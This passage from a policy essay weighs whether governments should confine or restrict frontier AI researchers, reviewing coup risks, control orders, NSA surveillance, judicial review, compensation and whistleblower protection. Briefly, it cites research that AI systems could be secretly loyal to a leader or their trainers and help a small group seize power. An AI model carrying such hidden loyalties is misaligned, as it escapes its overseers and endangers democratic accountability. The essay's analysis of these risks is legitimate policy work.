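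Others share the concern about concentrated power but don't propose the same remedy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an extreme case in which one country, company or person holds almost all global power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, explain how a small group could gain that much power. Coups have normally needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. AI systems that did the same work could be loyal only to a leader, or secretly loyal to whoever trained them. Forethought's summary of the report, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters.

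This makes the reply from Scher and colleagues a serious one, since a country without any controls on AI could lose its democracy too. But they compare the whole agreement with no agreement. Most of the benefit they describe would come from stopping large training runs, which inspectors can do by monitoring chips. Their comparison therefore does not show that a government also needs to confine researchers, and the political risk of each control needs its own justification.

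Confinement might even make a power grab easier. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several groups, and that governments buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Strict limits on who may know about frontier AI would work against these measures by leaving the knowledge with a few approved people. Engineers who can resign, talk to a rival company or testify abroad are also a check on their employer. A head of state who planned to misuse a government AI project would have good reason to keep its staff silent and in the country.

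Broad access is also dangerous because it would give more people the means to cause a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and whether people can contest decisions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies may develop abilities in intelligence analysis and cyberwarfare that only states used to have, without the democratic checks that states face. A government could address that danger by inspecting the companies, which would intrude much less on their staff than travel restrictions.

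### Safeguards and how they have performed

Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards against abuse. Similar protections have a mixed record.

An AI law could restrict only a narrow, published class of people, defined by past work on large training runs. Britain's control orders, which replaced the detention of foreign terrorism suspects in 2005, restricted where named suspects could go and whom they could meet. Only 52 people were ever under one, partly because the government had to justify each order to a court. American loyalty screening, by contrast, began with every federal employee and used a vague standard. Lawfare warns of the risk of unpublished standards in government reviews of AI models, where approval could depend on a company's good relations with officials.

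**Expiry dates** work best when renewal forces a public debate. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave an expiry date to the law that the National Security Agency (NSA) later used to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. Congress extended the law several times while most of the public didn't know about the collection. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed it in 2013, the next expiry date gave opponents leverage, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Without publicity, renewal can become a habit, as it did with Vanunu's exit ban. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. A fixed limit on how long each person can be restricted is a stronger safeguard, but parliament can raise it. Britain set a two-year limit when it replaced control orders with a milder system in 2011, then extended the limit to five years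 in 2021.

**Independent judges with access to secrets.** The NSA programme shows that these judges also need to hear both sides. A special court that sat in secret and heard only the government repeatedly approved the collection. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court heard both sides and ruled that Congress had never authorised it. Congress then allowed the secret court to appoint security-cleared outsiders to argue against the government.

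Recent American rulings show both the strength and the limits of judicial review. In July 2026 a divided appeals court held that intelligence officers dismissed over diversity work must be allowed to appeal (Law360, *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*). Two months later another divided court accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons for excluding Anthropic's models from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). A researcher could not be sure whether her own judges would defer to the government.

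**Paying the people it restricts** gives a government a reason to restrict fewer of them, but only if it has to pay during the restriction. The United States confined about 120,000 people of Japanese descent in the Second World War, and in 1988 Congress awarded each survivor $20,000. The money acknowledged a wrong, but it came more than forty years too late to restrain the government. The Australian Institute of International Affairs suggests a fairer bargain, in which people whose training the public has paid for might in return accept a cooling-off period or report their later jobs. Even generous pay may not restrain a rich government that is frightened enough to pay it.

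**Protection for whistleblowers.** In 2019 an intelligence official used a legal complaint procedure to report President Trump's telephone call with Ukraine's president, and the complaint led to Trump's impeachment. The procedure worked, but people who had helped with it remained exposed to retaliation. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the security clearances of a list of people, including the whistleblower's lawyer, Mark Zaid. The government argued that courts should not review the decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Trump effort to yank whistleblower attorney's security clearance* (2025). Judge Amir Ali rejected that argument in December. PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* notes that several other judges in the same district had already stopped the government from punishing lawyers in this way. Bloomberg Government's *Trump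 DOJ Appeals Revival of Whistleblower Lawyer's Clearance* (2026) reports that the government appealed. An AI whistleblower law would therefore have to protect the researcher's lawyer as well, and let both of them challenge retaliation by officials in court.

Reports to parliament can be false or misleading. In March 2013 a senator publicly asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not "wittingly". The senator knew this was wrong, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so. Totals can also mislead. When the Eisenhower administration announced that 2,200 people had left under its security programme, Republican speakers presented the figure as evidence of subversion, although Time reported that it included drinkers and debtors.

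Questions about such numbers helped prompt congressional hearings on secrecy in 1955, which eventually led to the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. A useful report on AI exit bans would state how many people were under one, for how long and on what grounds, and how many bans a judge had cancelled. It could do this without naming any researchers or describing any methods.
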